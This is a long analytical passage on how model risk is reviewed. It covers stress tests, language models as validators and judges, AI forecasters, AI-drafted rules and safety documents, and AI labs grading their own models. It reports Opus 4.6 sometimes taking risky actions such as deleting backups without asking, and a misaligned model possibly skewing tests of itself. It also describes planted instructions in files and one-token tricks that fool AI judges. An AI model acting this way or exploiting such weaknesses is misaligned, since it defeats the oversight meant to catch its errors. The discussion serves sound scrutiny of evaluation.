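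For risks like this, most of the useful scrutiny has to focus on the model's assumptions, which makes effective challenge more important but also harder to judge. A reviewer can support an objection to a VaR model by pointing to nine exceptions, but usually has only an argument against a catastrophe model, and a manager who doesn't want to pay for a second power supply can call that argument speculation. Some of these objections will be speculation, and the institution can't use a count of past explosions to find out which reviewers have good judgement. Forecasting tournaments give only indirect evidence of that judgement, because they score people on more ordinary questions.

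### Stress tests, near misses and precursors

An institution can learn something about a catastrophe before it happens by running a stress test, which calculates the loss in a severe scenario regardless of how likely the scenario is. For portfolios of CDO slices and similar credit products, the Basel Committee requires banks to replay the market movements of five periods between June 2007 and June 2009. Banks must also repeat each test assuming the immediate default, with no recovery, of the one, two, three and four companies whose failure would hurt the portfolio most.

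A test that assumed a 5% fall in price could have exposed the danger in UBS's AAA securities that VaR concealed. But someone would have had to choose that figure before 2007, when recent prices gave little reason to pick one so large, and a risk manager who proposed it would have been challenging the assumption that AAA securities were safe. The Basel scenarios hold interest rates and exchange rates fixed, and banks calculate the losses with their own pricing models, so any fault in those models carries over into the test. The Basel Committee says its scenarios don't cover every source of stress and requires banks to devise additional ones.

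Near misses are more common than disasters, and they can prove a model wrong. If the plant's engineers expected each pump to fail on 1 start in 100 and one pump failed on 5 of its first 20, they would know without waiting for an explosion that their estimate was too low. Near misses can also falsely reassure people. Each time one pump fails and the other takes over, the staff see the backup working as designed, but they don't learn what happens when the power goes out.

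A better guide is a precursor, an event that must happen before a particular kind of accident can. Here the precursor is a power cut in the pump room, even if nobody needs the pumps when it happens. A supply that is down 1/500 of the time is down for about 17 hours a year, so a year of maintenance logs would support the reviewer's estimate far better than 20 years without an explosion. The plant may well have already had those logs, but its engineers had no reason to include them in the risk model until someone asked what the two pumps had in common.

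## Language models as reviewers in banks and public agencies

A language model could have checked what the two pumps had in common. Unlike a credit score, it can read a plant's wiring diagrams and maintenance logs, identify the shared power supply and write a finding about it. It could take over effective challenge at a bank in the same way, by reading everything the developers submit about a model and questioning their assumptions.

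People can mistake a fluent explanation for evidence of testing. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can also run code and use other software, might write in a validation report that "Default estimates are accurate in every region" after recalculating default rates from the loan records. It might also have paraphrased the developers' documentation, or included the sentence because validation reports usually contain one like it. A reader can't tell which from the sentence alone. Human validators can also skip the testing, but a person who writes 60 pages about a model has at least spent weeks with it, whereas an agent can produce them in minutes without opening the loan file.

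### From submission to approval

The developers of the small-business score in the first section counted renegotiated loans as repaid, so they estimated a default rate of 2% instead of 5%. Suppose the bank has an agent do most of the validation, supervised by a human validator.

1. The developers submit their documentation, code, data and test results. The agent reads all of it, which few human validators have time to do, but every page comes from the people whose work it is checking. The files could even contain text that the agent treats as an instruction, such as a note that a certain test is unnecessary.
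2. The agent lists what to test. If it takes the list from the developers' own section on assumptions, the meaning of "repaid" won't be on it, because the developers never thought of it as an assumption.
3. The agent rebuilds the score from the same data and settings and gets the same results. This shows that the code does what the documentation describes. The 2% comes out again because the renegotiated loans still count as repaid.
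4. The agent assesses the design. The documentation explains that renegotiation "resolves" missed payments, and the agent may put this in its own words as if it were its own judgement. An agent that asked for the later payment history of those loans could find the error here.
5. The agent compares estimates with outcomes. It may copy the developers' tables, or recalculate them from records that contain the same mistake.
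6. The agent drafts its findings, the human validator edits them and a committee approves the score. The committee has now read the developers' claim twice, in different words, and may take the second version for an independent opinion.

A good agent could still beat a rushed human validator at several of these steps, especially the fourth. The bank needs to know whether the agent found something the developers had not told it, and existing demonstrations don't settle this.

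### Agent crews for building and checking models

In *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services*, Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025) built two "crews" of AI agents while working at the US card company Discover. The first crew splits and explores the data, chooses a method, and trains, evaluates and documents a model. The second validates the model by checking the documentation against a modelling guide, rebuilding the model, assessing its conceptual soundness and testing it on distorted data. Each crew also has a "judge" agent that comments on the other agents' work, and a human expert assigns the tasks and corrects mistakes.

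The modelling crew did reasonably well compared with outside models. On a public dataset of card transactions, its model caught 81.6% of the frauds, compared with 70.4% for the best model from H2O AutoML, a program that selects and tunes models automatically. The AutoML model raised slightly fewer false alarms. On a dataset of loans, the crew's model was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for AutoML's model and 93.7% for a solution from the data-science website Kaggle.

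The validation crew had no such benchmark. Its replication agent took the type of model and its settings from the modelling crew, so their results were almost certain to match. The compliance agent found that the documentation followed the modelling guide, which an AI had written for the demonstration. The most useful result came from the testing agent, which shifted the inputs in the loan data and found that accuracy fell from 93.4% to 79.1%, and the share of predicted defaults that were real fell from 97.2% to 52.2%. But an ordinary script could apply the same distortions, so this result doesn't show what the language model contributed.

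The crew had reason to challenge the model built on a third dataset, which covered card applicants. The model was right about 99.9% of the time, and its most important inputs included family size and whether an applicant had a work phone. An experienced validator would probably suspect that information about the outcome had leaked into the inputs, though the accuracy may have an innocent explanation, such as very few applicants having fallen behind on payments. Okpala and colleagues had rejected one of the Kaggle fraud solutions because of data leakage, but here they took the model's resistance to distorted inputs as a sign that it had captured the patterns well.

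They also checked every output and piece of code by hand. That is sensible in a demonstration, but a bank that did the same would lose much of the time it hoped to save. The crews ran on older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but a replication agent that copies the developers' settings would miss the same problems with any model.

### Crediting an agent only for what it adds

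A bank that introduces agents usually digitises its records and automates its standard tests at the same time. If validation then improves, the agents may get credit for faults that the tests found. Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a protocol to separate the agents' contribution from that of the other changes. The control is a workflow with no language model, where fixed tests run on version-controlled records and people approve the work. The bank then adds one agent task to this workflow and credits the agent only with faults that the control had not already reported.

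To test the scoring, Ahmadi Achachlouei made six versions of an artificial credit score and planted five faults in them. The control workflow reports three of the faults. In one version, a wrong weight gives an applicant 561 points instead of 536, which turns a refusal into an approval. Another version puts borrowers who use exactly 80% of their available credit in the wrong group, and its test plan also omits that value.

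A reviewer can find the other two faults only by questioning what the developers wrote. In one version, a note describes the default estimates as acceptable, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults when the model predicted 20. If those defaults were independent, chance would almost never produce so many. In another version, the developers studied the effect of using applicants' districts but left out the figures needed to see how this affected different groups.

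The last two versions have no faults. One of them contains three changes that make the code look different but don't affect its results. The six versions contain 14 such harmless differences as decoys, and a reviewer who reports them as defects wastes the bank's time.

Five scripted policies then served as reviewers for all six versions. The ideal policy gives the correct answers. The parrot restates whatever the control workflow reported. Escalate-all adds an escalation and a general request for more evidence to every case. The decoy flagger reports harmless differences as defects, and the anchored policy adopts the developers' statements.

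| Policy | Cases right | New faults found | Decoys reported as defects | Unnecessary actions | False developer claims adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 14 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Parrot | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 14 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Escalate-all | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 14 | 12 | 0 of 3 |
| Decoy flagger | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 9 of 14 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Anchored | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 14 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

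The four flawed policies each get four of the six cases right on simple accuracy, but none of them finds a fault that the control workflow missed. In two of those four cases the workflow had already reported the faults, and in the other two there were no faults to find. A bank that looked only at the first column could not distinguish a policy of believing the developers from a policy of questioning them about everything.

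If a fixed test could have detected a fault that the agent found, the bank adds that test to the control workflow before the next round. Ahmadi Achachlouei did this once, adding a check that compares defaults with estimates for each group of borrowers. The parrot's score then rose from four correct cases to five without a change to its script. The ideal policy received separate credit for finding the fault first.

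The agent also has to save enough staff time to pay for itself:

hours to save per validation = (fixed cost ÷ number of validations + other costs per validation) ÷ hourly cost of staff

If an agent has a fixed cost of $100,000 and other costs of $100 per validation, and staff cost $150 an hour, a bank needs to save 14 hours per validation to break even if it does 50 validations, and about 67 hours if it does ten. The hours that people spend checking and correcting the agent must be subtracted from the hours saved.

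No real agent took part in the evaluation. Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote the faults, the policies and the rules for scoring them, so the results show that the scoring can separate known behaviours, but not how a language model would perform. Earlier versions of the evaluation passed all their own checks despite containing nine defects between them. One defect was that the program meant to compare the deployed score with its specification never ran the deployed score, so every comparison passed. AI-assisted reviews led by Ahmadi Achachlouei found all nine defects. This is mildly encouraging for AI reviewers, but nobody measured how many the author would have found alone.

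### Biases of language-model judges

The protocol has two human validators score an agent's work. Many developers use another language model instead, as Okpala and colleagues did with their judge agents. Researchers have documented several ways such judges react to the form of an answer rather than its content.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models acting as judges for 12 biases by altering answers or their presentation and checking whether the verdict changed. The tests included swapping the order of two answers, making one longer without improving it, attaching fake references, and telling the judge that most people preferred one of them. The strength of the effect varied with the model and the type of change. Validation reports could easily produce similar effects, since a weak argument can come with 40 references and a confident summary.

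In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to decide whether an answer matched a reference solution, then submitted answers with no content. A single colon, or a phrase that normally introduces reasoning, such as "Thought process:", was often enough for the model to mark the answer correct. Training a judge on examples of these empty answers greatly reduced the problem, but that protects only against tricks that someone has already found.

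*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also favoured models trained on text written by the judge itself or a related model. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate this from unjustified favouritism. Better models were generally better judges, but when they answered incorrectly, they were also more likely to prefer their own answer. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this bias. Adding a second judge from another company gives limited protection, since the 2026 tests by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different companies share many errors.

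Most of these experiments used short answers and language models that have since been replaced, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a bank. People also give too much weight to length and references. But a bank can easily test its AI reviewer by submitting the same risk model twice, once with the developers' confident claims and once without them. If the findings change, the reviewer was giving weight to the claims.

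### AI forecasters

Language models can also state probabilities directly, and forecasting tournaments measure how accurate these are. In summer 2025 a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting contest with several hundred entrants. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute used its ForecastBench test to compare language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The test used the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. From the trend in scores, the institute projected that the models would catch up in late 2026, with a wide margin of error.

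These are good results, and they come from questions whose answers nobody knew in advance. An institution might therefore want such a system to estimate the chance of a disaster. But tournament scores barely register errors about rare events. If an event has a true probability p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for a wrong forecast. A forecaster who gives 60% when the truth is 50% is penalized 0.1², or 0.01. One who gives 1% when the truth is 0.1% has exaggerated the risk tenfold but is penalized only 0.009², or about 0.00008. The gap between the scores of GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was about 250 times larger than that second penalty. A logarithmic score more severely penalizes a forecaster who puts a risk far too low, but only after the event has happened.

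A forecast about the next ten years can't be scored for ten years, and developers will have replaced the system that made it long before then. Testing the system on past questions is quicker, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that information from after the forecast date can leak into such tests. Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects old questions of the form "Will this happen before 2040?" and keeps only those that already have an answer. Almost all the answers will be yes, because such a question normally can't be answered no until 2040.

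Forecasting questions that resolve soon also test skills that matter less for predicting catastrophes. A system can do well on next month's election or interest rate by quickly reading today's polls and news, but no news report contains the chance that two backup pumps will fail together for the first time. An AI forecaster is more useful for predicting the precursors of a catastrophe, such as a power cut in the pump room. It could estimate the chance of a power cut there this year, and the plant could check many such forecasts within months.

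### Transport rules drafted by AI

Public agencies have begun to use language models on documents that affect safety. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, citing internal records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals.

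At the time of that report, the department had done fairly little. In December 2025, it had demonstrated Gemini to more than 100 employees. The presenter typed in a topic, and Gemini produced what looked like a formal proposal for a new rule, although one employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing. A staff member also told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft a still-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration.

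The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. He expected Gemini to do its part in no more than 20 minutes. According to meeting notes, he said the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one: "We want good enough." The presenter thought Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing, which gave one employee the impression that the staff's job would be to proofread.

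Proofreading can catch a wrong date or a garbled sentence, but it is a poor way to find a hazard the draft omits, because nothing in the text points to it. An engineer who writes a pipeline rule has to work through how a pipeline can fail, and one who only edits the finished text may never do that. The department had also lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of Donald Trump's second term, and more than 100 of those who left were lawyers.

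US law provides an outside check. An agency has to publish its proposal, consider public comments and justify the final rule, and a court can strike down a poorly justified rule. Ascher (2026) argues in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that agencies which rely too heavily on language models expose themselves to such court challenges. However, courts look mainly at the reasons an agency gives, and language models easily produce plausible reasons. A judge might catch a false citation or a contradiction, but could have trouble telling whether any official weighed the argument before signing it. Newhouse (2026) reports in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

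Agencies also use AI to read what the public sends them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool for analysing comments, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how a British government tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses about reform of the water industry into themes in about two hours. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, or about 1.6 seconds per response. If reading one takes a minute, they could have read at most 1,320 responses, or less than 3%. That may be enough to confirm that the themes are right overall, but the experts would probably miss an engineer's warning about a hazard that nobody else had noticed, unless Consult had picked that response out.

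### Nuclear safety documents prepared by AI

The US nuclear industry has published more detail. Before a reactor can run at a Department of Energy site, analysts have to write a long safety document that describes the plant, what could go wrong and the protections in place. Commercial reactors need a licence from a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has its own format for safety documents.

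*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Idaho National Laboratory in which a Microsoft tool built on GPT-4o drafted one chapter of a documented safety analysis for a hypothetical reactor. The chapter gave a general description of the plant and an overview of its safety case. Experts found it an acceptable first draft. Sinha Roy and colleagues expect the tool to halve the work of writing these documents, but this forecast is based on one chapter. That chapter relies heavily on summarising existing information, which language models do well, so its success is weaker evidence of how well the tool would handle the analysis of accidents.

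In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced a second test. Everstar's AI tool Gordian turned a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages in the form of an NRC licence application. The work took one day, while a team would normally need four to six weeks. The department said an expert had checked the result and that the tool had also identified information missing from the source documents. Finding such gaps is part of a reviewer's job, and people who have read the same files many times can easily overlook them.

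Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the tool needed to get better at distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges, a weakness the department's announcement left out. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs between 500 and 700 °C and must never exceed 850 °C. If a draft gives 850 °C as the top of the normal range, every number still comes from the source documents and the citations are correct, but operators who followed the draft would have no safety margin. An expert reviewer would have to notice that one misused number in 208 pages of fluent text.

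Neither test was part of an application to build a real reactor. The department plans a pilot using approved safety documents from volunteer companies, and wants experts to review and refine drafts instead of writing them. It also plans a "reviewing agent" to compare AI-written documents with the NRC's guidance before submission, which would help find omissions. But if the agent is built on a language model similar to the one that wrote the documents, it may confuse limits and ranges in the same places, and the department has not published any test of how often this happens.

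### When people leave the process

Some people expect humans to withdraw further from reviewing. ProPublica reports that Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity official at the Department of Transportation, told a conference in January 2026 that people would eventually just oversee "AI-to-AI interactions". *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes a system for finance in which software modules, many of them AI agents, would monitor models inside each firm, at the regulator and for independent auditors. Humans would still review some high-risk decisions. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes a register of a bank's AI agents. The register can withdraw an agent's approval without human sign-off. In a simulation of 17 agents, one agent's failure automatically blocked the six that depended on it.

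Automatic blocking of this kind is fairly safe, because a mistake only stops an agent that could have kept running. Automatic approval is more dangerous, especially if the firm, the regulator and the auditor all use agents built on the same language model. Nagaraj and Lee call this a common exposure.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loss of human scrutiny could weaken people's influence over institutions as well as let errors through. This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or seeking power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers, so people can influence both by refusing to cooperate. If AI systems do the work, institutions can ignore people with fewer consequences. Elections and laws would still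 exist, but citizens would find them harder to use once they no longer understood or staffed the institutions they were trying to correct. Competition would discourage any one company or country from keeping people in the process if they slowed it down. The changes could also reinforce each other, for example when companies that profit from automation use the money to lobby for rules that permit more of it.

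Robodebt supports part of the argument, because automation removed the conversations in which officers used to discover mistakes. But the remaining staff who reported the fault could not change the scheme, and only a court case stopped it. So keeping staff preserves feedback only if they can change what the institution does, and some of the most effective feedback comes from outside.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the paper on the web forum LessWrong. He doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could make AI systems reliably follow their users' intentions at little extra cost. People could then ask their own AI systems what was going wrong and have the systems act for them, much as a client relies on a good lawyer. He was more worried about AI systems that don't follow their users' intentions, and about small groups using AI to seize power.

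The reply is strongest where the people affected have capable AI systems of their own. A Robodebt recipient with such an assistant could have learned within minutes that an average doesn't prove a debt, and had an appeal ready the same day. The reply is weaker inside an institution, where the head of lending who ignored the validator's 5% would also have an agent that follows her intentions and helps her defend the 2%. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism and don't estimate how likely it is or how fast it would work. Their argument depends heavily on whether people keep some power over institutions that no longer need their labour. Past automation is a limited guide to that because it always left institutions dependent on large numbers of people.

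## AI developers using AI to assess their own models

Companies that build language models now use them to help test new models before release. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, has disclosed that a Claude model helped repair the software that was measuring it.

### From tests to a release decision

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a long report on what the model can do and how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, describes an assessment with five main steps.

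1. Engineers built tests, along with software to run them and record the results. They tested several versions saved during training, including some without safety training.
2. Automated audits assessed thousands of transcripts, the records of what the model had written and done. Staff also studied particular behaviours in more depth.
3. Three specialist teams, two of them for biology and cyber security, summarised the results in a report on the model's dangerous capabilities.
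4. Another internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised the report.
5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, received both documents and decided which level of safeguards the model needed.

In a bank, the Alignment Stress Testing team would belong to the second line of defence. It can criticise the report, but the decision rests partly with a chief executive who is also responsible for the company's sales. Outside groups, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Apollo Research, also tested the model.

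Opus 4.6 itself helped with the test software and the analysis of results. Teams of staff remained responsible for the report and the critique.

### A model that helped to debug its own tests

Anthropic's engineers used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the test software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could use such work to influence the measurement of its own abilities. It did not think the risk was significant in this case, because it considered models trained with its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of this kind and had found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6.

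The second reason may be partly circular, because some of the evidence about the model's goals could have come from tests that the model had helped to debug. The first reason avoids that problem, but it is a general belief about how Anthropic trains its models, so it can't help identify a model that is an exception. Outside testers offer better protection if they use their own software.

A model can also distort its results by making an ordinary programming mistake. Take a test of some dangerous skill, where the company must add safeguards if the model succeeds in more than 50% of attempts. The model would succeed in 60%, but the software crashes in 30% of attempts and records each crash as a failure:

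measured success rate = 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%

The model appears safely below the limit. An engineer who expected about 40% has no reason to look for a fault. JPMorgan's managers similarly accepted a fall in VaR that staff had told them to expect.

Anthropic guards against underestimates by using the highest score from any saved version of the model. This helps if one version happens to do badly on a test, but not if the same crashes affect every version. Engineers could check for such faults by running the repaired software on an older model whose score they already know.

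Anthropic also warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand as models improve and schedules stay tight. The company's ordinary programming already faces similar pressure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review now limits how fast work gets done as Claude writes more of the code. If a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review, and Claude cuts the writing to half an hour, review goes from a fifth of the total time to four-fifths. Anyone who wants to speed up the work further will then want to shorten the review.

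### METR's review of the February risk report

Anthropic's policy at the time required further safeguards once a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". One worry is that AI development would then move too fast for people to make it safe. The company had planned to use benchmark scores to rule out this ability, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores at which the benchmarks could no longer do so. Anthropic then relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

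None of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher with current or near-future tools, although some thought it could if engineers built powerful enough software around it. In one automated test, an experimental set-up had already more than doubled the standard one's performance.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic cited a staff survey in arguing that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed this argument with access to some unpublished material. Its review, published in May, found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

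METR thought the survey was very weak evidence because Anthropic had asked too few people, offered answer choices that were too coarse and framed the questions badly. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR also thought the argument overlooked partial automation. AI that cannot replace a researcher might still greatly speed up research, and that could be dangerous too.

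It also found a clear mistake. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which made the risk look smaller. If the survey had 16 participants, like the one in the system card, this hardly changes the statistics. By the formula for clean records in the section on routine testing, 16 "no" answers from randomly chosen employees would be compatible with up to 17% of all staff thinking "yes", and 15 with up to 18%. The larger uncertainty is whether the employees' opinions were right, which can't be settled by counting answers.

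METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. This evidence included METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote a second review to account for the changes. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR still objected to the survey and to the neglect of partial automation, so the expected changes did not resolve its main criticisms. It had also recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

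METR can be favourable too. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model and thought the evidence was generally presented clearly. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

The May review therefore had expertise and a fair degree of independence, but much less standing to influence decisions. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for three months, so the review could not affect its release. The review also did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

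### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, a more direct measure of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale created by the research group Epoch AI. At level 0 AI has no part in a task. At level 3 it does large parts of the task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it does everything without a person.

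Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

Anthropic used Claude to assess how much AI contributed to its own AI research and development, according to the Chinese news outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader then assigned the levels of AI contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI and the lack of a standard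 method.

It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would benefit more from a figure that is too high or too low. A high figure would make Claude look more capable to customers, and to investors if the company sells shares to the public, while a low one would make dangerous levels of automation seem far off. The index is therefore under less one-sided pressure than a trading desk's VaR, but an honest error could still make it too high or too low.

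To check the index, people would have to rate a random sample of the tasks from the original records without seeing Claude's ratings, which might otherwise anchor them. Their overall agreement with Claude would not be enough. Suppose Claude rates 260 of 1,000 tasks as level 4 and people agree with it about 900 of them. The other 100 could fall out in very different ways:

| How Claude's 100 errors fall | Tasks truly at level 4 | True share |
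|---|---|---|
| 50 rated too high, 50 rated too low | 260 | 26% |
| All 100 rated too high | 160 | 16% |
| All 100 rated too low | 360 | 36% |

People and Claude would agree 90% of the time in all three cases, so Anthropic would need to publish the errors in each direction to show which case applies. It would also help to have two people rate each task separately, since a task on which people disagree has no clear right answer to judge Claude against.

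Checking the ratings would not show whether Anthropic had rated the right tasks. An AI agent leaves a record of everything it does, but a researcher may solve a problem on a walk and leave no record of it, so work records could make Claude's part look larger than it was. To test for this, someone could ask a random group of staff to log their work by hand for a week and see how much of it is missing from the task list.

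The rise since February is probably more reliable than the level. If Anthropic used the same grader for both months, the February figure of under 1% shows that the grader does not rate everything highly.

### An outside estimate of the speed-up

The index shows who does the work but doesn't measure how much faster it goes. METR studied the speed of progress inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

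METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with wide uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. Staff told METR that research still advances mainly through AI-assisted work rather than fully autonomous work. This is consistent with the index's finding of no tasks at level 5, but it doesn't confirm the 26% figure.

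In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speedup does not carry over to the whole company. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them supports METR's earlier doubts about relying on staff surveys.

The outside study also used more recent data than the public had. The system card for another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave an estimated speed-up of 1.7 times, while METR's comparable figure was 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR also examined the public and private versions of an August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown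 calls, research group says*.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. That is a serious reason, since publication could make the problem worse, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

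The estimate may have consequences under Anthropic's own safety policy. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company has already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy. As with JPMorgan's VaR limit, the party bound by the threshold also has a large say in the measurement.

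### Claude models judging Claude models

A Claude grader may share errors with the Claude model it assesses, as the language models in the studies by Goel, Kohli and others did. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking the user first. A model might, for example, delete an old backup to make room for the file it was told to save. If the developer trained the grader and the model on similar examples of helpful behaviour, the grader may rate the deletion as useful initiative, though a system administrator would consider it a disaster.

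Anthropic's graders and staff noticed this tendency, and the company reported it. But nobody knows how many other cases they missed, and that number can't be worked out from a grader's own records.

The main argument for automated graders is that they can read far more transcripts than people can. If a person needs 15 minutes to read a transcript, reading 10,000 takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work. Without automation, a developer would read far fewer transcripts and so would miss rare problems. Even a grader that misses many kinds of problems can therefore find more than a small team of excellent human readers.

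Automated graders can also be more consistent than people, which helps when a developer compares two models. Suppose a grader misses 40% of harmful acts. If the old model commits 10 per 1,000 transcripts and the new one commits 20, the grader reports 6 and 12. Both figures are too low, but they correctly show that the rate has doubled. The comparison is misleading if the new model's harmful acts are of a kind that the grader misses more often.

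People can check the grader if they read transcripts it has passed. Reading only the ones it flagged would reveal its false alarms but not the problems it missed. Suppose it passes 9,900 transcripts and 50 of these contain a serious problem. Someone who reads a random 200 of the 9,900 will find one problem on average, but has a 36% chance of finding none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read nearly 600.

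People play only a small part in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated system reviews their work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases reach people, or about one for every 2,000 transcripts flagged. Reading the worst cases first makes sense if the aim is to stop harm quickly, but reviewers cannot tell from these cases how often the system gives a serious case a low priority.

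A developer could also ask a second model to review a draft of the system card. This could be very useful for checking claims against data, and might well have caught a missing survey answer counted as a "no". It would do little about errors already in the data. If a grader had wrongly passed 50 transcripts, the draft would match the grader's results, and the second model would find nothing to correct.

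Outside testers can bring different assumptions and may think of tests that the developer did not, but their results are also limited. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that people can learn much from such results beyond the specific settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An outside group that receives a finished model for a short time will also learn little about how the developer trained it or who decided to release it.

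### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet.

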